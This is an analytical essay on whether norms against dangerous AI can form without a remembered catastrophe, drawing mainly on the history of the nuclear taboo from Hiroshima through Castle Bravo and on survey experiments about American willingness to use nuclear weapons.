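# Whether norms against dangerous AI can form without a catastrophe to remember

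## The argument that restraint needs a remembered catastrophe

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a history of how opinion turned against nuclear weapons, cites estimates of 70,000 to 80,000 immediate deaths in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki. Every government that has had to make decisions about nuclear weapons since then has known what they do to a city, and many people think this knowledge helps explain their restraint.

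Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that future systems could do as much damage as a nuclear war, or more. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, a dispatch from Silicon Valley, Garton Ash (2026) reports that Elon Musk sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killer robots murdering everyone, and that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, is more pessimistic. AI has not caused a catastrophe on that scale, so those who want companies and governments to hold back from its most dangerous kinds can argue only from forecasts, laboratory tests and small incidents.

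In July 2026 Cooper (2026), then Britain's foreign secretary, published *Britain’s place in the new world order*, an essay that listed technological change among the causes of growing dangers in world affairs. She argued that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after Hiroshima, and that the world must not wait for "an AI equivalent". The Next Web highlighted that line in *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. If governments agreed on nuclear weapons only after seeing a city destroyed, her argument needs a reason to expect them to act sooner on AI.

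The pessimistic version of this thought is older than Cooper's essay and comes from online discussion of AI risk. In this version, the world already had a violent example of what nuclear weapons do by the start of the Cold War, and then had decades to get used to the danger. A sufficiently powerful AI system would be new when it was most dangerous. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, and if it had not yet done anything terrible, people would be less cautious with it than they ever were with nuclear weapons. On this view, AI lacks a defining catastrophe, a real and vivid disaster that a society remembers as showing what a technology can do.

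### Norms, taboos, laws and plain restraint

The debate conflates several things that can exist separately. The simplest is restraint, which means not building or using something one could build or use, for whatever reason. The Next Web notes that Anthropic, an AI company, once held back a powerful model for fear that it could help people find security flaws in software. That act of restraint alone is not evidence of what other companies think they ought to do.

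*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour, meaning how actors with a given identity, such as states, ought to behave. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications it prompts. In the 1990s the United States insisted on keeping land mines in South Korea, and it went to some trouble to explain why. It would have had no need to explain if no norm against mines had been forming. A norm can therefore exist while a powerful state openly departs from it.

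A taboo is an especially forceful norm. Tannenwald defines it as a prohibition meant to protect people and societies from behaviour they regard as dangerous, and her example is the first use of nuclear weapons. She uses "taboo" for the belief that nobody should use them, not for the eighty years of non-use, which the belief may or may not explain. People who hold a taboo expect something awful to follow if anyone breaks it, and in time they stop weighing the matter case by case. The nuclear taboo is also a bright line. Everyone would know at once that a state had used nuclear weapons, and would expect the world to be different afterwards.

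Nuclear non-use is an imperfect fit for the idea of a taboo, as Tannenwald admits, because nuclear states may own the weapons and openly prepare to use them. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* treats their war plans as a sign that use is entirely thinkable. That is a fair objection to the strongest reading of "taboo", on which leaders never consider using the weapons, but a weaker one to the claim that leaders feel a strong presumption against use, since armed forces plan for many things their governments would be very reluctant to order.

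Chemical and nuclear weapons also differ in law. States have banned chemical weapons by treaty, so anyone who uses them breaks an explicit rule, whatever they feel about it. No such ban covered nuclear weapons when Tannenwald wrote. The World Court had found in 1996 that using them was generally unlawful, but it declined to decide whether a state fighting for its survival could lawfully do so. Since Tannenwald wrote, 122 states have backed a treaty that declares all nuclear weapons illegal (Goddard and Larkin 2025, *Nuclear Shibboleths*), but no state that possesses the weapons has joined.

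These distinctions determine what the nuclear case is evidence for. A government might not use its bombs because it fears retaliation, has too few of them or sees no military use for them, which would be restraint without a taboo. When Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina did not, and Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain why Britain didn't use them. The case is suggestive but not decisive because, as Goddard and Larkin point out, a nuclear state facing an opponent without nuclear weapons may still fear that opponent's allies, or worry about making nuclear use more likely in a later crisis. Memory of a catastrophe might matter even to a purely calculating government, since a threat deters only those who grasp how bad the damage would be, but governments could also have learned that from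 weapons tests.

### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that these people need an organisation to work from and a way of describing the problem that others will take up. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 changed his life. He helped to found what became the Red Cross and to secure the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals.

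A cascade begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink find that this tipping point seldom comes before about a third of all states have adopted it, though they add that some states matter more than others and that no theory yet predicts when tipping will occur. After that point, governments adopt the norm even without domestic pressure, because they want to be seen as legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. Votes for women followed this course. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 for twenty states to grant them, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it in May 1997, and by December, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had accepted the treaty.

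The United States stayed out of the land-mine treaty, but the norm cascade went ahead without it. Petrova, who studied that treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm spread when campaigners and sympathetic governments actively promote it.

In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Few now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Many norms never get this far. The temperance movement, for example, never reached a tipping point, though it shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery.

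Catastrophe has a modest place in this scheme. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that wars and economic depressions can discredit old ideas and start a search for new ones. But the suffrage campaign did not grow out of a disaster. Solferino horrified Dunant, but he then had to win over military commanders, who had presumably seen battlefields themselves without reaching his conclusion. On this account, a disaster gives campaigners an opportunity that somebody still has to use. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is *necessary* must be making a narrower claim, about norms that restrain dangerous and attractive technologies.

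### The argument set out

That narrower claim can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The taboo on using nuclear weapons rests on the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
2. People take seriously the dangers they can recall, and discount the ones they cannot.
3. Governments restrain dangerous technologies after disasters, and seldom before.
4. Imagined disasters, and disasters narrowly avoided, cannot do the work of a real one.

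Therefore no strong norm against dangerous AI will form before an AI catastrophe.

A society can learn from a catastrophe only if it survives well enough to do so. If the first AI catastrophe could be unrecoverable, society cannot rely on learning from it, and any norm against dangerous AI would have to form without the memory of one.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Because "seldom" leaves room for exceptions, the premises show at most that a strong norm is unlikely to form in time. How unlikely depends on how rare the exceptions are and on whether AI resembles them.

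People grant the premise about Hiroshima most readily. Goddard and Larkin, summarising the scholarship on the taboo, write that the norm grew out of revulsion at what the United States had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tannenwald's history complicates this account, because about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing, and the taboo began to emerge only in the 1950s. The main tests of premise 1 are therefore what happened between the bombing and the taboo, and surveys of how people judge nuclear use now that few can remember 1945. Even a favourable result would show only that a remembered catastrophe can support a taboo against one weapon, and would leave open whether something else could have done so.

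Premise 2 is a question for psychology, particularly research on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Work on norms gives it some indirect support. Finnemore and Sikkink report a finding that norms spread well across cultures when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short, as it is when a land mine takes off someone's leg. The path from a decision about how to train an AI system to somebody's death could be long and open to dispute at every step. But norms against smoking suddenly strengthened once people learned what second-hand smoke does to bystanders, even though that harm is slow, mostly statistical, and not tied to a single event people could remember.

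Two kinds of evidence bear on premise 3. Political scientists have studied what follows a focusing event, a sudden and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time, and their work bears on whether disasters produce restraint. The "seldom before" half depends on the cases in which states gave up a weapon, or scientists a line of research, before it had caused a disaster. Those cases will apply only partly to AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an argument that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, because tens of firms in many countries develop it, and that policymakers should therefore put norms of responsible behaviour ahead of trying to lock the technology down. But a norm for AI would have to bind companies as well as states, and nobody knows what a third of the relevant actors would mean in that case.

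Premise 4 matters most in practice, because without a catastrophe people have only fiction, near misses and small accidents to draw on. In AI debates, a "warning shot" is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. One reason to doubt that warning shots will work is that people can take a failure everyone survives as proof that failures are survivable. Another is the pace of AI progress. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advances in AI used to come as distinct events that people stopped to assess, whereas large jumps now come month to month and look like steady progress from outside. The post compares the public to a spectator beside a racetrack who sees the same blur whether a car passes at 150 miles an hour or 400.

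The four premises also leave out a substitute, the memory of another technology's disaster. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Richard Price's argument that the prohibition on chemical weapons drew strength from a much older prohibition on poison. Campaigners had to build that connection, and others have built similar ones since. Cooper is attempting something similar when she speaks of an AI Hiroshima, asking people to fear one technology because they remember another.

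## What Hiroshima contributed to the nuclear taboo

Americans showed little sign of a nuclear taboo in 1945, which suggests that the bombing of Hiroshima was not enough to create one. When Gallup polled them between 10 and 15 August, within days of the second bomb, only 10 per cent disapproved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. Later that month, 69 per cent told Gallup that developing the bomb was a good thing. By Tannenwald's account, the only protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists.

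The war had made destruction on this scale familiar. American bombers killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries on 10 March 1945, and most American leaders saw the atomic bombings as more of the same. President Truman justified them as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities. He also argued that the bombings saved American lives, which became the standard defence. The air force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in future wars. Since the bomb had apparently worked, Hiroshima could easily have become a precedent for using it again. Tannenwald contrasts this with the precedent of poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second.

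According to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*, nearly 70 per cent of Americans in October 1945 believed that nobody should ever use atomic weapons again. A person could believe this and still approve of the bombing of Japan. Many Americans seem to have continued to hold both views, because between 53 and 59 per cent still approved of the bombings in Gallup polls from 1990 to 2005, long after the taboo had taken hold. But a wish that nobody will use a weapon is weaker than a rule against one's own government using it first. Tannenwald finds majority support for that rule only from the mid-1950s, most of a decade after Hiroshima.

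### Radiation, censorship and memory

The survivors soon learned that the atomic bomb, unlike incendiaries, caused radiation sickness. *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (Malloy 2012) recounts how Michihiko Hachiya, a Hiroshima doctor injured by the bomb, noticed eleven days afterwards that many of his patients were losing their hair and bleeding under the skin. Some died even though they had come in with minor wounds and seemed to be recovering. On 26 August he posted a notice in his hospital about radiation sickness.

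Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, tried to discredit reports of deaths from radiation. He telephoned an army surgeon with no expertise in radiation, who told him that the delayed deaths came from ordinary burns and that the rest was propaganda. American survey teams then went to Japan and confirmed that the bomb's first burst of radiation had caused lingering and fatal illness. In November Groves changed his position and told a Senate committee that doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die". When asked whether the bombs had left any radioactive residue in the two cities, he said there was none, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

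Malloy suggests Groves feared that if people understood that the bomb killed invisibly, and kept killing after the fighting stopped, they might class it with chemical and biological weapons. Tannenwald reads the campaign in much the same way. *The Little-Known History of U.S. Secrecy and Censorship*, republished by Transcend Media Service, describes officials who celebrated the blast and worked to suppress information about the radiation, which for years remained the least understood of the bomb's effects. Most people therefore knew Hiroshima as a city destroyed by an enormous explosion, and in that respect it was not so different from Tokyo.

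The suppression was far from complete. In 1946 *The New Yorker* gave an entire issue to John Hersey's account of six people who had been in Hiroshima, which described the fever, nausea and death caused by radiation sickness. According to Al Jazeera's *Public opinion is split as US marks 80th anniversary of Hiroshima bombing*, Hersey's reporting helped change how Americans saw the bombings. It may well have done so over the long run, but a short-run effect is hard to find, since Tannenwald describes a public that was not particularly bothered by atomic bombs until the early 1950s. That delay is a challenge to the view that vivid reporting of a catastrophe is enough to produce a norm.

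The American occupation restricted what people in Japan could say. Citizens of Hiroshima broke its regulations in October 1949 by holding the first rally to openly demand that governments abolish the atomic bomb. The *Presentation Speech 2024* for the Nobel Peace Prize awarded to Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation, acknowledged that many of the nearly 650,000 survivors had faced silencing, neglect and stigma. Their testimony is now central to how the world remembers the bombings. Yet Nishimoto (1995), in *History of Hiroshima*, credits a 1954 petition about a different bomb with arousing public interest in what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

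### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

Tannenwald traces the taboo to four processes that reinforced one another. Citizens put pressure on their governments, governments used moral arguments to discredit their rivals' weapons, individual leaders held back for their own reasons, and each year without nuclear use made later use harder to justify.

Truman is the clearest case of a leader whom Hiroshima itself changed. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of the damage and ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of "wiping out another 100,000 people" was too horrible. He also refused to let the armed forces keep the bombs, and in 1946 he put them under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, with the president alone able to order their use. He said the government had to treat the bomb differently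 from rifles and cannon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His revulsion restrained him from using it again during the Korean War, but he also began an immense nuclear build-up and made the weapons the centre of American defence.

The United Nations (UN) did much to establish the idea that nuclear weapons belong in a class of their own. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution called for eliminating atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The American science administrator Vannevar Bush had drafted that language a few months earlier, and he later recalled that he had chiefly biological weapons in mind. In August 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic explosives, radioactive materials, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable effects. Diplomats had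 now made the association that Groves worked to prevent, and they did so before there was any large public movement against the bomb.

Superpower rivalry helped the taboo form. Through the 1940s and 1950s the Soviet Union repeatedly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons while it built its own. A ban would have constrained the United States more, because the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces than the West and relied less on the bomb. In 1950 the World Peace Council, a communist-led body, launched the Stockholm petition for a ban, which Tannenwald says 500 million people signed. China's leaders joined the campaign hoping to discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea. The petition is still some evidence of public feeling despite these motives, since Tannenwald argues that the propaganda worked because many people outside the communist world, and several governments,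 already disliked the weapon.

The Korean War also began the record of non-use. In the summer of 1950 American and South Korean troops came close to losing the area around the port of Pusan, their last foothold, and later that year Chinese armies entered the war against them. In December the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge Truman not to use atomic weapons. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) doubts that anyone was yet protecting a tradition. He could not recall the American government or public worrying much about showing that nuclear weapons were usable. Whatever the reason, non-use in Korea later became a precedent.

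By October 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, was telling colleagues that they must somehow "remove the taboo" from using nuclear weapons. The date matters in judging how much Hiroshima contributed, because Dulles, who was well placed and hostile to the restraint, was describing something he saw as a taboo nearly five months before the accident that set off the mass movement against nuclear testing.

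### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, in the Castle Bravo test, on an islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a territory it then administered for the UN. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), which draws on government documents, reports that the planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) estimates that the explosion vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water. Much of this fell back as radioactive dust.

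Some of the fallout from the Castle Bravo test at Bikini in March 1954 landed on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away. The Americans took two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap and nearby Utirik, and many fell gravely ill. In April, Marshallese representatives asked the UN to have the tests stopped or, failing that, to secure proper precautions and compensation. American officials conceded that the suggestions were reasonable, but replied that the tests served general peace and security and that the islanders had no medical reason to expect permanent harm. Officials planned to take Rongelap's people home in May 1955, then postponed their return because the atoll was still unsafe.

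A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was fishing 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area. The navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. American radar and spotter planes missed the boat, and nobody had warned its crew of a test. Fallout reached them about an hour and a half after the explosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. The US government had meant to keep the details of the test secret, but on 14 March the *Lucky Dragon* docked at Yaizu with 23 contaminated men aboard.

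The American response made things worse. For security reasons, specialists sent to help would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. The US embassy asked the Japanese government whether any of the fishermen had communist connections, and the foreign ministry found none. The US military then enlarged the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, which closed a large part of the Pacific to Japanese boats. At the end of March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a largely misleading press conference but admitted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. On 23 September Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died of liver disease that radiation may have aggravated. The United States gave his widow about $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for losses from the tests.

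Housewives and fishmongers in Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs. It had 250,000 signatures within a month and 20 million by the end of 1955, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*. The No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum gives a count of more than 30 million, and the blog Ten Thousand Things from Kyoto (2014) gives 32 million. The Stockholm petition nominally had far more signatures, but an international communist organisation backed it, whereas the Tokyo petition began with neighbours in a community centre.

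One contested death roused people more than the destruction of two cities, partly because the occupation had ended in 1952, and with it the restrictions on talking about the bomb. The kind of harm also mattered. The historian Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that Bravo made people realise that contamination could reach them through food, water and air, a long way from any target. Japanese scientists were soon checking tuna for radiation. Fallout was already reaching people in peacetime, possibly from their own government's tests, whereas Hiroshima had shown what would happen to an enemy city in a war.

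That was as true in America and Europe as in Japan. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. After the Bravo test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it because they thought the United States would lose its technical lead. Organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States turned the alarm into a lasting movement. Tannenwald finds that fear of fallout drew the largest protests. She argues that the movement changed how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something more insidious, closer to poison or disease.

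Hiroshima and Bravo are hard to separate in Japan. The historian Robert Jacobs, quoted in Ten Thousand Things from Kyoto, says that Japanese people saw themselves as the first victims of the atomic bomb and then of the hydrogen bomb. Because they remembered 1945, they understood what the fishermen's symptoms meant. The petition in turn brought public attention to the survivors of 1945. Calls for a ban grew louder after Kuboyama's death, while campaigners were planning a world conference for the tenth anniversary of the bombings (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2025). Parents in Britain or America did not need that memory to worry about strontium in milk, though it may have made them worry more.

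### The campaign to make the bomb ordinary

While the protests grew, the Eisenhower administration was trying to persuade people to regard small battlefield nuclear weapons as ordinary arms. These weapons looked cheaper than large conventional forces, and a threat to use them would be more believable if the public accepted them. In October 1953 the president approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as being as available for use as other munitions. In December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them first if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

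Dulles made the moral case for nuclear weapons, calling the distinction between them and conventional weapons false and arguing in 1957 that newer bombs could confine their destruction to chosen targets. He also seems to have understood that one acceptable use might do more than any number of speeches to make nuclear weapons acceptable. When Vietnamese forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford discussed helping the French with atomic bombs. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that both men also wanted to make the use of such bombs internationally acceptable. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and put out propaganda in favour of nuclear weapons, some of which they knew to be false.

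The campaign failed, as the men who ran it admitted in private. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make America look as ruthless as Germany had. He mentioned that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought such weapons wrong on religious grounds. The following year Eisenhower said that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but that world opinion was more powerful in making the United States follow certain policies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in 1958, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere.

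This is the best evidence in Tannenwald's history because neither man shared the taboo, which Dulles expected to disappear eventually, and both had every reason to deny that it constrained them. Their complaints show that by the late 1950s a government with an enormous arsenal regarded moral opposition as a real disadvantage of using the bomb, though not that the taboo alone kept them from using it.

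### Convention, reputation and fear of retaliation

Schelling's simpler explanation is that nuclear weapons are different largely because people perceive them as different, and everyone knows that everyone else does. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional ones, and some planners asked what could be wrong with using a small one. The answer was that people would argue about how small is small enough, whereas using no nuclear weapons at all is a clear line. Theorists call such a line a focal point, a solution that people settle on without an explicit agreement because it stands out from the alternatives.

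The taboo could then apply even where no lives were at stake. A 1970s proposal would have generated clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject it unanimously and without argument, as though the objections were obvious. Such a convention also becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had "loosed the atom" against another in "19 peril-filled years", and Schelling was struck by the implication that those years were an investment that a single use would throw away.

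On Schelling's account, people need only recognize the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and expect others to recognize it. They don't have to remember Hiroshima with horror. Tannenwald replies that focal points depend on circumstances, and that somebody had to create the line and then defend it each time engineers made a smaller nuclear bomb. The two accounts answer different questions. Schelling explains why an all-or-nothing rule is easier to keep than a partial one, while the UN definition, the petitions and the defeat of Dulles's campaign help explain why such a rule existed.

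In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition, reserving "taboo" for prohibitions that people obey without reasoning about them. He argues that nuclear states hold back chiefly because using the weapons would damage their reputation, but also because they feel a growing obligation to go on as before. He adds that the tradition suited the superpowers, because it made their possession of the bomb look more legitimate while they tried to stop others from acquiring it. That is hard to reconcile with the American resistance of the 1950s, though it fits the following decades better. Paul thinks the awareness of nuclear horror began with Hiroshima, but that the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s entrenched it more powerfully.

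Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, can account for non-use without a taboo or much memory of Hiroshima. Scott Sagan, whose objection Tannenwald discusses, attributes non-use mainly to prudence, including material constraints and worry about setting precedents. Fear of retaliation surely explains a great deal about relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It explains less about the Falklands War, or about the Soviet war in Afghanistan, in which Schelling never heard anyone discuss the possibility that Moscow would use nuclear weapons. The timing also counts against it, since Tannenwald places the nuclear stalemate in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to emerge. All these explanations have predicted the same behaviour since 1960, so the 1950s are the better test. In that decade American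 leaders complained about opinion while their own military chiefs believed the United States was ahead.

### If the bomb had only been tested

If Japan had surrendered in July 1945 and no city had ever suffered a nuclear attack, would there still have been a nuclear taboo?

There is a fair case that a nuclear taboo would have formed without Hiroshima. American scientists already understood by 1940 that nuclear fission would produce dangerous radiation. In June 1945, a group of them argued in the Franck report for alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan, and hoped that public disapproval might come to rule out the bomb, as it had ruled out gas. The largest protests were about nuclear testing, and hydrogen bombs, with their fallout, would presumably have been developed in time anyway.

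The idea has also had one short trial, which went badly. The United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 and used one on Hiroshima a few weeks later. The test did not make President Truman hesitate. But he was fighting a total war, and Malloy shows that he and his closest advisers knew almost nothing about radiation, because the project's managers had kept that knowledge compartmentalized. Malloy thinks that a better understanding might at least have changed the discussion of how to use the bomb. Still, a test in a desert shows how large an explosion is, whereas Truman seems to have been affected by the reports and photographs from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

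Korea is the hardest part of the counterfactual in which Hiroshima was never bombed. In 1950 there was no fallout movement and no long record of non-use, but Truman had already used the bomb twice and did not want to do it again. Tannenwald concedes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Without Hiroshima, the first nuclear attack could well have come in Korea, and nobody can say what would have followed. Schelling considers what might have happened if Truman had used the bomb in Korea after Hiroshima. The horror might have repeated itself and left a heavier curse on the weapon, or the bomb might have proved useful on the battlefield and become normal.

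The physicist Alvin Weinberg gave Hiroshima more credit for the taboo than most. In a passage that Schelling quotes, written on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing, he compared the commemorations to a great religious holiday and called this "sanctification" one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era. Partly for that reason, he regarded the bombing of Hiroshima, though not of Nagasaki, as fortunate. He may be right that ceremony sustains the taboo, but it can't explain where the taboo came from, because by Tannenwald's chronology the norm had largely prevailed a quarter of a century before that anniversary.

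Hiroshima was not enough to create the nuclear taboo. Most Americans approved of the bombing, their air force planned to repeat it, and the norm took years of diplomacy and campaigning as well as a second disaster, the Castle Bravo test. The evidence does not show that Hiroshima was necessary either, though it probably mattered a great deal in the early years, when so much depended on Truman. Nor does the taboo simply rest on the memory of Hiroshima, since much of that memory formed alongside the taboo and some of it afterwards. Still, this history gives only limited support to the hope that a norm can form without a disaster. Castle Bravo was a far smaller catastrophe than Hiroshima, but it left islanders sick and a fisherman dead, and the protest against it began in Japan, where people already knew what radiation sickness was.

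## How strong the nuclear taboo is as memory fades

On one measure, the nuclear taboo has strengthened as fewer people remember 1945. American approval of the atomic bombings of Japan was overwhelming that year but had fallen to 46 per cent by 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Anyone alive when the United States bombed Hiroshima is now at least eighty-one, so if the taboo depended on people remembering 1945, it should be weakening by now.

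Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, compares answers to a more detailed question. The share of Americans who wished Truman had quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender fell from 22.7 per cent in November 1945 to 2.9 per cent in 2015, while the share who opposed using any rose from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The share who would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area grew most, from 13.8 to 31.6 per cent. Many Americans now have no firm view. Mitchell, in *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945*, reports a 2025 Pew survey in which 42 per cent of Democrats called the bombings unjustified and 23 per cent called them justified. Moderate and liberal Republicans split almost evenly, and about a third of each group gave neither answer.

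These polls may reflect something other than a taboo growing stronger as memory fades. Japan is now a close ally, the hatreds of the war have cooled, and respondents don't have to give anything up. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suspected that Americans would answer differently if they faced a choice like Truman's.

### What people choose in an imagined war

They tested this with survey experiments, where researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the answers. In the first, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), they and Daryl Press asked Americans about a terrorist nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. Fewer than one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, but about half did when the conventional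 strike's chance was 45 per cent.

Sagan and Valentino ran the second experiment, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), in July 2015 with a representative American sample. Its scenario was closer to the situation in 1945. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the mock news article. The United States imposes sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people. This is the death toll at Pearl Harbor, though the mock article doesn't mention it. The United States then invades. After 10,000 American soldiers have died and the fighting has stalled, the president can either press on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the Iranian government into surrendering.

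The researchers varied the weapon and the number of Iranian civilians it would kill:

| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

The first two rows give a rough measure of people's aversion to the weapon itself. With the same number of dead, making the strike nuclear lowered support by about eleven points, but a majority still chose the bomb. Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty lowered support by only another eight points. When the researchers asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike anyway, just over 59 per cent said yes, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

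In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino conclude that most Americans do not regard the first use of nuclear weapons as taboo when an enemy has provoked them and American soldiers' lives are at stake. People who held a taboo would not weigh the military benefits of breaking it, but those benefits strongly influenced participants in both experiments.

But some respondents were not simply weighing consequences. Another version of the Iran story offered a peace deal that would leave Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble reports that 41.1 per cent took the deal, while 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Preble interprets this as a desire for vengeance, since saving American soldiers no longer required a bomb. Stanford News reports that a large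 majority of those who favoured nuclear use partly blamed the Iranian people for the attack because they had not overthrown their government.

### How the price changes the answer

In the Iran scenario, many American troops would die if the United States kept fighting without nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, reports an experiment that varied the number of deaths. In autumn 2024, researchers presented versions of the same war to 2,957 American adults, recruited through an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. The sample had equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Depending on the version, the story they read put the American deaths from continuing the ground war at between 100 and 40,000, or mentioned only political tension at home and no troop deaths.

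When the article gave no figure for American deaths, 13.8 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Support rose to 50 per cent when the article put American deaths at 40,000. Support for a strike that would kill two million rose less, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Support was higher in 2015, when 55.6 per cent chose the smaller strike to save only 20,000 soldiers, but the researchers recruited their samples differently, so the gap is weak evidence that Americans have become more cautious.

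The article explains the pattern partly by psychic numbing, the tendency of people's feelings not to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. A hundred thousand deaths and two million both seem like very large numbers when people consider them separately. Support for the two strikes hardly differed when the projected loss was 1,000 soldiers or fewer. People also cared about reducing losses to zero. Saving 8,000 soldiers attracted more support when it meant that none would die than when it reduced deaths from 20,000 to 12,000.

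Later in the survey, the researchers offered everyone both nuclear strikes as well as the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, which would kill two million, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, because 169 people who had chosen the ground war now chose the smaller strike. Some thought it looked good by comparison with the larger one. This is a problem for the idea that the taboo is a bright line, since people who had rejected a nuclear strike accepted it once they saw a worse one.

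Even so, about 70 per cent of all choices in the study were to continue the ground war. Some people wrote that nuclear weapons were evil or would end civilisation, and others that soldiers had accepted the risk of dying and civilians had not. Many Americans seem to hold something like a taboo, but a great many others do not, and their number grows as the war gets worse.

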